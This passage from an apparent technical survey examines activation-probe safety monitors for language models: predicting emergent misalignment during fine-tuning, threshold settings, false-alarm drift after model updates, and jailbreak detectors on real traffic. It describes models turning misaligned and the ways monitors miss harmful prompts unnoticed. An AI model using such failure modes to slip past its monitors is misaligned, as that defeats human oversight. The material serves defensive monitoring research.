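Here x is the averaged activation, and training on labelled prompts sets the weights w and the constant b. If x had only three components, (2, −1, 0.5), and the weights were (0.8, 0.5, −0.4), the weighted sum would be 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.9. With b = 0, the score would be 0.71.

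Averaging a probe's scores across a long prompt can dilute a brief signal, just as a long window does in a driving monitor. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) found that probes trained on short prompts worked poorly on long ones, where a harmful request may take up a small part of the text. The paper's own designs use the highest-scoring token or the highest-scoring stretch of ten tokens. Google has since put probes based on this work into its Gemini models. Probes trained with different seeds varied a lot, so the team trained many and selected the best. Their advantage carried over to the test data, unlike that of the Mars frost classifiers.

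Probes add little computation because they read activations the model already computes. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) recommends them as a first stage that passes suspicious conversations to a more compute-intensive check. Two monitors from 2026 also read activations, and the researchers tested how changing each monitor's settings affects it.

### Watching a model while it is fine-tuned

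Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a narrower set of examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned on insecure code also began to recommend dangerous actions in unrelated conversations, which they called emergent misalignment. Edward Turner and colleagues then produced it by fine-tuning on harmful medical advice. Researchers test for it by asking the model many questions and grading its answers, which takes a lot of computation to repeat throughout training.

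Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, predict the result of that test from activations alone. They chose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five instructions that embody it and five that contradict it. They paired each instruction with 30 questions, which gave 150 activations on each side. The trait's direction d is the difference between the average activations of the two sides, scaled to length 1.

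Every ten training steps, they gave the model 115 neutral prompts and averaged its activations. The change since the start of fine-tuning, measured along a trait's direction, is

drift = (h_now − h_start) · d / ‖h_start‖,

where h is the average activation and ‖h_start‖ is its length before fine-tuning. Each checkpoint thus has seven drift values, one per trait. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, converts them into a predicted misalignment rate.

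Nghiem and colleagues trained the forest on measured misalignment rates. At each checkpoint the model answered 72 open-ended questions, and GPT-4o graded the answers. The misalignment rate is the share of usable answers with an alignment score below 30 out of 100. The calibration data came from 624 checkpoints, covering four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, four datasets and three seeds. A checkpoint counts as dangerous if its measured rate is above 6 percent, and the monitor raises an alert if the predicted rate is above that threshold.

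On 468 checkpoints from three other datasets, the monitor missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 5 of 251 safe ones, with an AUROC of 0.989. But it rarely gave advance warning. In the 24 runs that became dangerous, the first alert came at the same checkpoint as the danger in 16, earlier in 4 and later in 4. An alert at the same checkpoint is still useful because training can stop there, and the model may already have learned most of the task. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), models fine-tuned on insecure code had learned an average of 93 percent of the task before misalignment appeared.

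### Why 6 percent and not 5

Nghiem and colleagues chose the 6 percent level by leaving out one seed at a time. They trained the forest on two seeds, predicted the rates for the third, and repeated this until every calibration checkpoint had a prediction. They then compared levels from 1 to 20 percent using an F-score, which combines precision and detection rate into one number:

F_β = (1 + β²)·C / ((1 + β²)·C + β²·M + A),

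where C is the number of correct alerts, M the number of misses and A the number of false alarms. F1 sets β to 1 and gives misses and false alarms equal weight. F0.5, which Nghiem and colleagues used, sets β to 0.5, so one false alarm lowers the score as much as four misses. That is an unusual preference for a safety monitor, though a reasonable one if each alert triggers an expensive evaluation.

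The counts below follow from the percentages they report.

| | Level of 5% | Level of 6% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous checkpoints | 188 | 167 |
| Alerts | 164 | 163 |
| Misses | 30 (16.0%) | 14 (8.4%) |
| False alarms | 6 (1.4%) | 10 (2.2%) |
| F0.5 | 93.6% | 93.4% |

The F0.5 scores are almost equal, and Nghiem and colleagues preferred 6 percent because it roughly halved the miss rate. But this level determines both which checkpoints count as dangerous and when the monitor raises an alert. The forest learns from the measured rates, so its predictions don't depend on the level. Raising the level from 5 to 6 percent therefore removed one alert and added none, so it can't have caught any dangerous checkpoint that the monitor missed at 5 percent.

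The misses fell because 21 checkpoints with measured rates between 5 and 6 percent no longer counted as dangerous. The monitor had raised no alert for 16 or 17 of them. If the definition of danger had stayed at 5 percent, alerting at 6 percent would have missed 30 or 31 checkpoints, no fewer than before. Nghiem and colleagues say that the lower miss rate applies under the 6 percent definition, but a reader could easily mistake it for an improvement in the monitor.

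The full range of levels has the same problem. The miss rate fell from 18.9 percent at a level of 4 percent to 8.4 percent at a level of 6 percent, but with a fixed definition of danger, a higher threshold can only raise the miss rate or leave it unchanged.

A better argument for 6 percent rests on two estimates by Nghiem and colleagues. They expect noise to produce a rate of about 1.4 percent in an unmodified model, or one answer in 72, and they place the start of clearly noticeable misalignment at about 8 percent. If all 72 answers are usable, four bad answers give 5.6 percent and five give 6.9 percent, so the two definitions differ by one answer. Many labels near the boundary therefore depend partly on luck.

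The problem is more serious when the level moves further. Nghiem and colleagues tested models that were already misaligned before the monitored fine-tuning began, and the original monitor never raised an alert for them. After recalibration, a level of 22 percent gave a miss rate of 21 percent and a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, but at that level a checkpoint could count as "safe" while giving misaligned answers 20 percent of the time.

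The solution is to fix the definition of danger first and then vary only the alert level. Nghiem and colleagues did this in another test, where they calibrated the monitor on models fine-tuned with LoRA and applied it to models in which fine-tuning changed all parameters. LoRA trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters alone. With danger fixed at 6 percent, lowering the alert level from 6 to 3.5 percent reduced the miss rate from 21.7 to 8.9 percent and raised the false-alarm rate from 0 to 2.6 percent. They found the 3.5 percent level using the test labels, so a user could not have known it in advance, but the improvement is real because the definition of danger stayed the same.

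### New datasets, prompts and models

Leaving out a whole calibration dataset was a much harder test than leaving out a seed, which is easy because the forest has been trained on the same dataset with two other seeds. Without the medical-advice data, the monitor missed 85 percent of that dataset's dangerous checkpoints for the LLaMA model, and all of them for Qwen and Gemma.

The good result on new datasets depends partly on how similar they were to the old ones. Two of the three new datasets contain harmful financial or professional advice, which resembles the medical advice in the calibration data, and the third caused no dangerous misalignment in these models. When Nghiem and colleagues removed all harmful advice from an enlarged calibration set, the miss rate on advice data was 7.6 percent. When they also removed a dataset about reckless sports, the miss rate rose to 68 percent. A likely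 reason is that the calibration data for Qwen and Gemma then contained no dangerous checkpoints. A random forest averages rates from its training data, so it can't predict a rate above the highest one in that data. It therefore could never have raised an alert for these two models.

A forest trained on the four smaller models had mixed results on new models. It missed none of the 49 dangerous checkpoints of the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, at a false-alarm rate of 7.4 percent, but missed all 55 dangerous checkpoints of the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen. Retraining the forest on that Qwen model's calibration runs reduced the miss rate to 16.4 percent.

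The wording of the instructions used to find the trait directions affected how many cases the monitor missed. After GPT-4.1 paraphrased them, misses rose from 4 to 19 at the same alert level, although the AUROC barely changed, from 0.989 to 0.984. The choice of prediction method similarly affected false alarms. Gradient boosting, which also combines decision trees, had an AUROC of 0.983 but raised 29 false alarms, compared with the forest's 5. The calibration data gave no clear reason to prefer the forest, so a user could well have chosen gradient boosting.

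### D2-Monitor and its two settings

Most language models write one token at a time. A diffusion language model starts with a masked response and fills it in over many steps, processing the whole text again at each step. *D²-Monitor*, by Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), uses these repeated passes to detect harmful prompts.

A linear probe scores every step. The score, taken before conversion to a value between 0 and 1, is positive for unsafe and negative for safe. A step counts as a hesitation if its score is less than a margin τ from zero. If the number of hesitations is at most a cut-off λ, the linear probe classifies the prompt by majority vote over all steps. Otherwise, a larger second probe classifies it, using only the steps from the first hesitation to the last. For example, if 9 of 32 steps are hesitations, the prompt goes to the second probe when λ is 4 but not when λ is 12.

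The number of hesitations is a good sign of a prompt's difficulty. The linear probe's F1 score was about 30 points lower for prompts with the most hesitations than for prompts with none. Of the prompts sent to the second probe, 64 to 88 percent were deliberate attacks, compared with 47 percent in the whole dataset.

Both settings, τ and λ, can be changed without retraining. Liu and colleagues set τ so that about half of the examples contained a hesitation. For λ, they chose the value that needed the least computation while keeping F1 on validation data close to the best. They then varied λ from 4 to 27 on ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts, with a monitor trained on the same dataset. F1 varied by less than 0.8 points, although the sizes they report imply that the second probe handled about 39 percent of prompts at λ = 4 and 13 percent at λ = 24.

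Liu and colleagues also trained the monitor on another dataset, WildGuardMix, and varied τ and λ together on ToxicChat. F1 varied by 3.5 points with one type of second probe and 3.3 with the other. Changing the training dataset affected F1 far more than either setting did. F1 was about 90 percent for monitors trained on ToxicChat and between 73 and 75 percent for those trained on WildGuardMix, even though they had chosen τ and λ for the WildGuardMix monitors using labelled examples from ToxicChat. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) likewise found that a probe's threshold did not carry over from one dataset to another. Its probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

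### What a flat F1 curve proves

Liu and colleagues conclude that λ needs no precise tuning, and *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar claim about a setting of its own probe. A flat sensitivity curve is good evidence that no value in the tested range ruins the monitor, but much weaker evidence that users will get the same alerts whichever value is chosen.

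Suppose a test set has 100 harmful and 900 harmless prompts, and three settings give these results (the numbers are invented).

| Setting | Correct alerts | Misses | False alarms | False-alarm rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 30 | 5 | 0.6% | 0.80 |
| B | 80 | 20 | 20 | 2.2% | 0.80 |
| C | 90 | 10 | 35 | 3.9% | 0.80 |

F1 is identical, but C has seven times as many false alarms as A and a third as many misses. As *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) points out, two of the four counts can vary independently once the number of harmful prompts is fixed. F1 reduces them to one number, so many different pairs give the same score. With 100 harmful prompts, every pair with

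false alarms = 1.5 × correct alerts − 100

has an F1 of 0.80. A different weighting would separate the three settings but could favour either end. F0.5 is 0.88 for A and 0.75 for C, while F2, which gives more weight to misses, is 0.74 for A and 0.86 for C.

Liu and colleagues report macro-F1, the average of the F1 for unsafe prompts and the F1 for safe ones, but it barely distinguishes the three settings. Their scores are 0.890, 0.889 and 0.887, a range of 0.3 points, which is well under the 0.8-point range of the λ sweep. Ordinary F1 also ignores correctly accepted prompts, a flaw that *What the F-measure doesn't measure* (2015) criticises. If the same alerts had come from a test set with 90,000 harmless prompts, the false-alarm rates would be a hundred times lower, but F1 would still be 0.80.

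A real monitor's macro-F1 and accuracy can stay almost the same while its miss and false-alarm rates change substantially. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama Guard, a language model that Meta built to classify conversations as safe or unsafe, on WildGuardMix. On another dataset, OpenAI-Moderation, macro-F1 rose only from 73.6 to 74.5 percent and accuracy fell from 75.3 to 75.2 percent, but the miss rate fell from 20 to 7 percent and the false-alarm rate rose from 27 to 33 percent.

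Liu and colleagues plotted only F1 for the λ sweep, so the false-alarm and miss rates could have stayed steady or moved in opposite directions. Plotting both rates for each value of λ would show which happened, without further training.

The prompts that raise an alert can change even when both rates stay steady. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, tested 768 probes while changing only how many prompts the language model processed at once and how precisely it stored numbers. The number of changed verdicts was two to nine times what the change in accuracy implied, because verdicts that became wrong largely cancelled out those that became right. Only 0.076 percent of verdicts changed for probes that read the prompt, but 2.8 percent changed for probes that read the model's response, mostly because rounding differences had led the model to write different text.

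## A fixed guardrail threshold after the model is updated

Unlike the rounding differences that Khatri studied, a new release of a language model changes the model's weights, and therefore the activations that a probe takes as input. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained linear probes to flag harmful prompts, set each probe's threshold to flag 1 percent of safe prompts, and then replaced the language model while keeping the probe and the threshold.

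### Sixteen updates, eighteen cells

The 16 updates are all pairs of public models with at most 9 billion parameters. Six of the seven updates in the study's first phase go from a base model, which has only learned to continue text, to the instruction-tuned version its developer released. The seventh goes from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, both base models. The nine updates in the second phase are four new releases of instruction-tuned models and five steps in the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Shire and Kim tested two of the first-phase updates on two datasets and every other update on one, which gives 18 test cells.

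Shire and Kim trained each probe on 3,200 of the 4,000 available prompts, half of them harmful on average. The five seeds determined which prompts each probe saw. They used the other 800 to choose the probe's settings, using only the old model. They set the threshold by applying the quantile rule to a separate set of safe prompts, with 1,000 in the first phase and 5,000 in the second.

To average out the sampling error in the threshold, they pooled the calibration and test prompts, randomly split them again 1,000 times, and reset the old model's threshold for each split. They then divided the new model's false-alarm rate by the old model's on the same test prompts and averaged this ratio over seeds and splits. A cell "fails closed" if the ratio is at least 2 and "fails open" if it is at most 0.5. They chose these limits after seeing the first scores, so the number of failures is descriptive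 and does not test a prediction.

### More false alarms or fewer detections

Eight of the nine first-phase cells failed closed. In the second phase, two cells failed closed, one failed open, and the ratios of the other six were between 0.78 and 1.17. The table shows eight of the 18 cells. The first-phase rows use prompts from the Aegis 2.0 dataset, and the second-phase rows use WildGuardMix.

| Phase | Update | False-alarm rate, new ÷ old | Detection, old → new | AUROC, old → new |
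|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mistral 7B v0.1, base to instruction-tuned | 17.4 | 39.6 → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| 1 | Gemma 2 9B, base to instruction-tuned | 6.8 | 41.3 → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| 1 | Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0 → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| 1 | Qwen2.5 7B, base to instruction-tuned | 1.6 | 37.1 → 42.7% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| 2 | OLMo 2 7B, base to first fine-tuned version | 5.9 | 71.0 → 89.8% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
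| 2 | Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both instruction-tuned | 2.3 | 77.3 → 83.9% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| 2 | OLMo 2 7B, next training step | 1.05 | 82.9 → 83.7% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| 2 | Mistral 7B instruction-tuned, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8 → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the first row, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01 to 15.12 percent. (The ratio of 17.4 is higher than 15.12/1.01 because it averages the ratios of the individual splits.) The AUROC fell by 0.0058, and no other cell's AUROC changed more.

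Detection rose in all ten cells that failed closed, so the harm comes from the extra false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 prompts are harmful. At the rates in the first row, the old model's guardrail gives 40 correct alerts and 100 false ones. After the update, it gives 79 correct alerts and about 1,500 false ones, so precision drops from 28 to 5 percent.

The last row is more dangerous, because the guardrail misses more harmful prompts and nothing draws attention to it. The false-alarm rate fell to about a twentieth of its old value, and the detection rate halved. On the same 10,000 prompts, correct alerts would fall from 74 to 37 and false alerts from about 100 to about 5. Precision would rise from 43 to 87 percent, so an operator who tracked only precision would think the update had improved the guardrail. This happened in a single cell, so it doesn't show how often updates have this effect.

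Four of the ten cells that failed closed are borderline. Their ratios average between 2.1 and 2.4 but fall below 2 in some of the 1,000 splits. Even in the clearest case, the Mistral update in the first row, the ratio ranged from 10 to 33 across the middle 95 percent of splits, so a study using a single split could have found a ratio near either end of that range.

The rate of false alarms rose more than average on safe prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. After the same Mistral update, a probe on a middle layer flagged 48 percent of the 250 such prompts in the XSTest test set, up from 5 percent. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* found a similar rise on another collection of such prompts. Its probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of them on four base models and 38 to 68 percent on distilled reasoning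 models, which developers had made by fine-tuning those base models on a stronger model's output. Those probes used a default threshold that nobody had set for a target rate, so the percentages themselves are not very informative, but the increase is consistent with the XSTest result.

### Why the two phases cannot be compared

Instruction-tuning a base model led to failures in eight of nine cells in the first phase, and later updates led to failures in three of nine in the second. These results do not establish that instruction-tuning does more damage, because the phases differed in other ways, any of which could account for the gap. In the first phase, both models received the raw text of the prompt, and the probe averaged the activations over all of it. In the second, instruction-tuned models received the prompt inside their usual chat template, and the probe averaged over the user's message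 only. The datasets and calibration set sizes also differed. Shire and Kim fixed the rule for selecting the second-phase updates before seeing any of their test scores, but no written rule survives for the first phase.

Input format matters within the second phase too. Both updates that failed closed there also changed the text the model received. Llama 3.1 adds a default system message, and the OLMo update switches from raw text to a chat template. Shire and Kim repeated the second phase with probes that read only the last position of the formatted prompt, and no cell failed closed. The ratio for the Llama update fell from 2.3 to 0.495, which barely counts as failing open, and the ratio for the OLMo update from 5.9 to 0.53. These probes also used newly selected layers and settings, so the reading position may not be the only cause, but probe design can evidently reverse the direction of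 the failure.

A controlled experiment by Shire and Kim gives better evidence on how the kind of update matters. They fine-tuned one Mistral base model with LoRA on different datasets for equal numbers of steps. After 25 steps, the false-alarm rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times the target for general instructions and 21 times for PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of safety training data. After 100 steps, it was 1.4 times the target for general instructions and 10 times for the safety data. The safety data moved the average safe prompt towards the harmful side of the probe. Shire and Kim suggest that this explains the false alarms, but they haven't proven it. They trained each version only once, so the result may partly reflect the particular run. The damage was largest after 25 steps, contrary to their prediction that longer training would do more, so a deployer can't assume that a brief fine-tune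 is harmless.

### A shift and a change of spread

Most of the change in the false-alarm rate follows from two numbers, the mean and the standard deviation of the safe prompts' scores. Let these be μ₀ and σ₀ on the old model and μ₁ and σ₁ on the new one. The two-moment model moves and stretches every old score x accordingly,

modelled new score = μ₁ + (x − μ₀) · σ₁/σ₀,

and then counts how many modelled scores reach the old threshold T. It keeps the shape of the old distribution, so it does not assume that the scores are Gaussian.

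The arithmetic is easiest to follow when they are. The false-alarm rate is then

1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. Measure scores in old standard deviations from the old mean, so that μ₀ is 0 and σ₀ is 1. A false-alarm rate of 1 percent puts T at 2.33. If an update raises every safe score by half a standard deviation, the threshold is only 1.83 above the new mean, and 3.4 percent of safe prompts reach it. If the spread also grows by 20 percent, the distance is 1.83/1.2, or 1.52 new standard deviations, and the rate is 6.4 percent. A shift of half a standard deviation in the other direction, with the old spread, would lower the rate to 0.24 percent.

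If the spread stayed the same, the same formula gives a shift of about 1.3 standard deviations for the Mistral update that took the rate to 15.12 percent, and a downward shift of a little under one standard deviation for the update that failed open. If the scores of harmful prompts move by similar amounts, their order relative to the safe ones barely changes, so the AUROC barely changes either.

The formula also shows that the same shift increases the false-alarm rate by a larger factor when the target is stricter. A shift of half a standard deviation multiplies a rate of 5 percent by 2.5, a rate of 1 percent by 3.4 and a rate of 0.1 percent by 4.8. When Shire and Kim set the thresholds for 5 percent, five of the 18 cells failed closed instead of ten, and the cell that had failed open still did. But a looser target does not make an update safe. Shire and Kim also tested whether each frozen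 threshold missed its target by more than the old model's sampling scatter. Of the seven first-phase updates on Aegis prompts, two did at 1 percent and six did at 5 percent. The scatter is smaller at 5 percent, but Shire and Kim found that this did not fully explain the difference.

They registered their predictions for the two-moment model in their own repository before computing any second-phase test scores. The predictions covered 63 combinations of update and layer, and the predicted change in the false-alarm rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the measured change in 90.5 percent of them. A version that allowed a shift but no change of spread was that accurate in 73 percent. Both figures overstate predictive skill, because the rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5 in 41 of the 63 combinations, so a model that always predicted no change would have scored 65 percent. In the 22 combinations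 with larger changes, the two-moment model was right in 17 and the shift-only version in 9, which is still good evidence that the spread matters as well as the shift.

The model explains a change after the fact but does not forecast it, because μ₁ and σ₁ come from the same test prompts whose false-alarm rate the model reproduces. Using the model as a check requires estimating μ₁ and σ₁ from other prompts.

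### Checks a deployer can run

After replacing its model, a company can score any prompt with the new version. It presumably still has the safe prompts used to set the threshold, and perhaps the labelled harmful prompts from the original evaluation. The obvious check is to recompute the AUROC on these prompts.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested probes with an AUROC of at least 0.75 across two models, four monitoring tasks and 12 kinds of update. Duan counted a fall in AUROC of 0.05 or more as a big drop, and a final AUROC below 0.70 as an operational failure. Quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory, caused a big drop in 1.9 percent of cases and no operational failures. LoRA fine-tuning caused a big drop in 43 percent and an operational failure in 14 percent. Probes for private information were the most fragile.

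None of the 18 cells in Shire and Kim's study has a problem by Duan's criteria. To compare checks on more data, they used every layer they had tested in the first phase, which gave 156 layer cells. They counted a cell as damaged if its false-alarm rate had at least doubled or halved. On average, about 103 cells per split were damaged. A rule that flagged a big drop or an operational failure found 1.9 percent of them.

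Under the Gaussian formula, an upward shift of 0.27 standard deviations in the safe prompts' scores, with no change in spread, is enough to double a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The worst case for the ranking is that the harmful prompts' scores don't move. Even then, if the safe and harmful scores have equal spreads and the AUROC starts at 0.917, it falls to 0.88, which is too small a drop for the rule to detect.

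The estimated-rate check applies the formula to the stored safe prompts. It computes the mean and standard deviation of their scores on both models and takes the ratio of the two estimated false-alarm rates,

G = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)].

The check raises a flag if G, averaged over the probe's seeds, is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the example with a shift of half a standard deviation and a 20 percent wider spread, G is 6.4. The check needs no harmful prompts or new labels. Shire and Kim evaluated it on test prompts that were not used to compute G.

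| Check | Damaged layer cells flagged | Undamaged layer cells cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC rule | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated rate, G | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Counting stored prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 96.6% | 54.3% |

Counting how many stored prompts now reach the threshold worked about as well as estimating the rate. The count makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but only about ten of 1,000 prompts reached the threshold before the update, so a few prompts can change the result. The estimate uses all 1,000 scores but assumes that the tail of their distribution is roughly Gaussian. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard test of whether two samples come from the same distribution, flagged almost half of the undamaged cells because it reacts to any change in the scores, including changes far below the threshold that cause no false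 alarms.

These percentages have no confidence intervals, and layers of the same model are far from independent. For the Qwen2.5 update, the estimated-rate check found on average only one of about three damaged layer cells. The proportion of damaged cells was also unusually high, at about two in three. If only one update in ten caused damage and the rates in the table still applied, half of the check's flags would be false. That seems acceptable, since a false flag requires little more than a closer look at the stored prompts.

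Comparing the activations themselves is less reliable. Between the Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 base models, linear centred kernel alignment, a common similarity measure with a maximum of 1, never fell below 0.993, yet the false-alarm rate tripled. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* found that the direction separating safe from harmful prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, and that the angle showed no clear relation to the change in AUROC.

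The AUROC is still worth recomputing, because other studies found that ranking got worse by more than this, and a company that measured only the false-alarm rate could miss it. The median change in AUROC was −0.037 in Duan's LoRA tests and about −0.009 in those of Shire and Kim, who say they can't explain the difference. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also found that standard probes degraded after LoRA fine-tuning, this time on refusal data, and that probes built on a model's similarities to a fixed set of anchor examples were more robust.

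### Setting the threshold again

If the false-alarm rate has changed, the simplest fix is to keep the same probe, score the stored safe prompts with the new model, and apply the 1 percent rule again to reset the threshold. Shire and Kim tested this with 1,000 prompts, and in all nine first-phase cells the average false-alarm rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target. Other safe prompts from the same source worked equally well.

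Those averages are over 1,000 splits, but a company resets its threshold only once. Given the usual sampling error for 1,000 safe cases, a single reset could plausibly give a rate anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.6 percent, which is still much better than 15 percent.

Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, recalibrates the whole range of a security detector's scores at every release. The method converts raw scores to a fixed scale on which 0.3 always means a false-alarm rate of 1 percent and 0.5 a rate of 0.1 percent. Customers who block at one level and send alerts at another can then keep their settings when the model changes. On credit-card transactions held back from the calibration, the actual false-alarm rates at those two levels were 1.02 and 0.10 percent. The test used one detector and one split, so it confirms the calibration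 but does not test a detector across successive releases.

Neither method guarantees a detection rate, because both set the threshold without using harmful prompts. Suppose safe scores are Gaussian with mean 0 and harmful scores are Gaussian with mean 2.5, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 gives a false-alarm rate of 1 percent and detects 57 percent of harmful prompts. If an update raises all scores by 0.5, the new threshold is 2.83, and both rates stay the same. If the update raises only the safe scores by 0.5, the new threshold is also 2.83 and the false-alarm rate is still 1 percent, but detection falls to 37 percent. The stored safe prompts have the same scores in both cases, so they can't be used to detect this drop.

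Shire and Kim's results show a mild version of this. On Aegis prompts, detection fell from 39.6 percent before the Mistral update to 35.1 percent after the update and a reset. On WildGuardMix, it fell from 71.3 to 62.6 percent. In the other first-phase cells, detection stayed close to the old rate or exceeded it. The reset also removes the extra detections that the old threshold had gained by flagging too much, which had reached 79.1 percent for Mistral on Aegis. Shire and Kim report the reset only for the first phase, so we don't know how much detection it would recover in the cell that failed open.

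*Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (2026) draws the same distinction for quantised models. A new threshold can correct a uniform shift in the scores, but a weaker signal requires a better probe. Telling which has happened requires labelled harmful prompts. Berlin likewise treats detection as a separate decision, made by comparing candidate models at the same false-alarm rate.

Several other repairs avoid new labels but are harder to get right. One sets the new threshold so that the same share of unlabelled traffic scores above it as before the update. This works if the share of harmful prompts stays the same. When that share rose from 1 to 5 percent in a test, harmful prompts filled most of the fixed share above the threshold, so the threshold rose and detection fell to between 20 and 32 percent. Setting the threshold on stored safe prompts avoids this problem, although the result is still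 valid only for prompts like them. The stored prompts also have to be trustworthy, because anyone who can add to them can move the threshold.

Duan recommends realignment, which fits a map from the new model's activations back to the old model's, using the same unlabelled prompts on both. It repaired all 111 degraded cases that Duan tried, where a case counted as repaired if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or rose back above 0.70. When Shire and Kim combined realignment with the old threshold, the AUROC stayed high. But in the first phase the false-alarm rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all nine cells with a general linear map, and in six of nine with a map restricted to rotations and reflections. Realignment may well be the better choice when the ranking has degraded, but the threshold needs checking afterwards.

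### The probe's own settings

Part of the change after an update depends on how the engineer built the probe. Regularisation is a penalty on large weights that keeps a probe from fitting its training prompts too closely. In this study, training minimised

½‖w‖² + C · (total error on the training prompts),

so a small C means a strong penalty. The best value on the old models was 0.001 or 0.003, while the standard software library uses 1 by default.

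Shire and Kim repeated parts of the analysis with C = 1. The largest fall in AUROC at any layer was 0.157, compared with 0.106 for the selected values of C. The choice of C also affected which repair looked better. With C = 1, for six of the seven updates, the map restricted to rotations and reflections brought the false-alarm rate closer to its target than the general map did, but with the selected values it did so for only two.

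The layer made a larger difference. In each of the nine first-phase cells, the highest ratio of new to old false-alarm rates at any tested layer was between 3.3 and 54. In an additional update, from version 0.1 to 0.2 of the Mistral base model, the ratio was 1.01 at the selected layer but 2.89 at another. A team that tested its update on one layer and ran its guardrail on another could therefore misjudge how much the false-alarm rate had changed.

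Smaller changes in the selection mattered less. When Shire and Kim kept near-duplicate prompts together while choosing the settings, 10 of the 20 second-phase selections changed, including two in the main test cells. For an update of Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, C fell from 0.003 to 0.001 and the ratio from 1.17 to 1.05. For the OLMo base model, the selected layer moved from 14 to 16 and the ratio fell from 5.9 to 5.5. When a small neural network replaced the linear probe at the same layers, seven of the nine first-phase cells failed closed instead of eight, and every ratio was within a factor of 1.5 of the linear probe's.

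## Thresholds set on curated prompts and used on real traffic

A change in the prompts, like a model update, can push a guardrail away from its target false-alarm rate. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect for detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a language model answer requests it would normally refuse. The study tested four detectors that read a model's internals, using four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna). The baseline was perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. The harmful prompts came from twelve published categories, and the study assumes that attackers do not adapt their prompts to the detector.

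### Two sets of prompts that act like settings

The score of a new prompt depends on a reference set of example prompts. The quantile rule sets the threshold from the scores of a calibration set, which contains only safe prompts. Changing the calibration set changes the threshold but not the scores, while changing the reference set can change every score, including those that determine the threshold. People choose both sets, so both are effectively hyperparameters.

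Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK) depends on its reference set very directly. The detector comes from *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026). Its reference set holds 800 safe and 800 harmful prompts, called anchors. At each layer of the language model, MTK sorts all 1,600 anchors by how close their activations are to those of the new prompt. It then finds the ten nearest safe anchors and averages their positions in the sorted list. If m_j harmful anchors come before the j-th nearest safe one, the average is

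r = 5.5 + (m_1 + m_2 + … + m_10)/10.

A prompt whose ten nearest anchors are all safe gets 5.5. A prompt whose three nearest anchors are harmful and whose next ten are safe gets 8.5. An isolation forest, which scores how unusual a case is compared with its training data, combines the values from all layers into one number. The forest is trained only on safe prompts, so a high score means the pattern is unusual, not necessarily that harmful anchors are nearby.

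The linear probe in the study learns its weights from the same 1,600 anchors. GradSafe computes a prompt's gradient, the direction in which training on the prompt would change the model, and compares it with the gradients of reference prompts. HiddenDetect compares a prompt's activations with a fixed direction associated with refusals.

### From curated prompts to real users

Zhang and colleagues set their thresholds on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and tested them on other Dolly prompts. At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, MTK detected 95 percent of one category on Llama-2. Tehabsim and colleagues got nearly the same result, with 93 percent detection and a false-alarm rate close to 5 percent on held-out Dolly prompts. They then applied the Dolly thresholds to 500 safe prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of messages from real chatbot users. The table compares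 the resulting false-alarm rates with the 5 percent target.

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

On WildChat, a second collection of real users' messages, 19 of the 20 detector-model combinations again exceeded the target. The exception in both collections was HiddenDetect on Mistral. The count of 19 slightly overstates the problem, because HiddenDetect's rate on Llama-3 was 5.2 percent, which is almost on target. With only 200 calibration prompts, chance alone could also produce a rate of up to about 9 percent, but 16 of the 20 rates in the table are higher than that.

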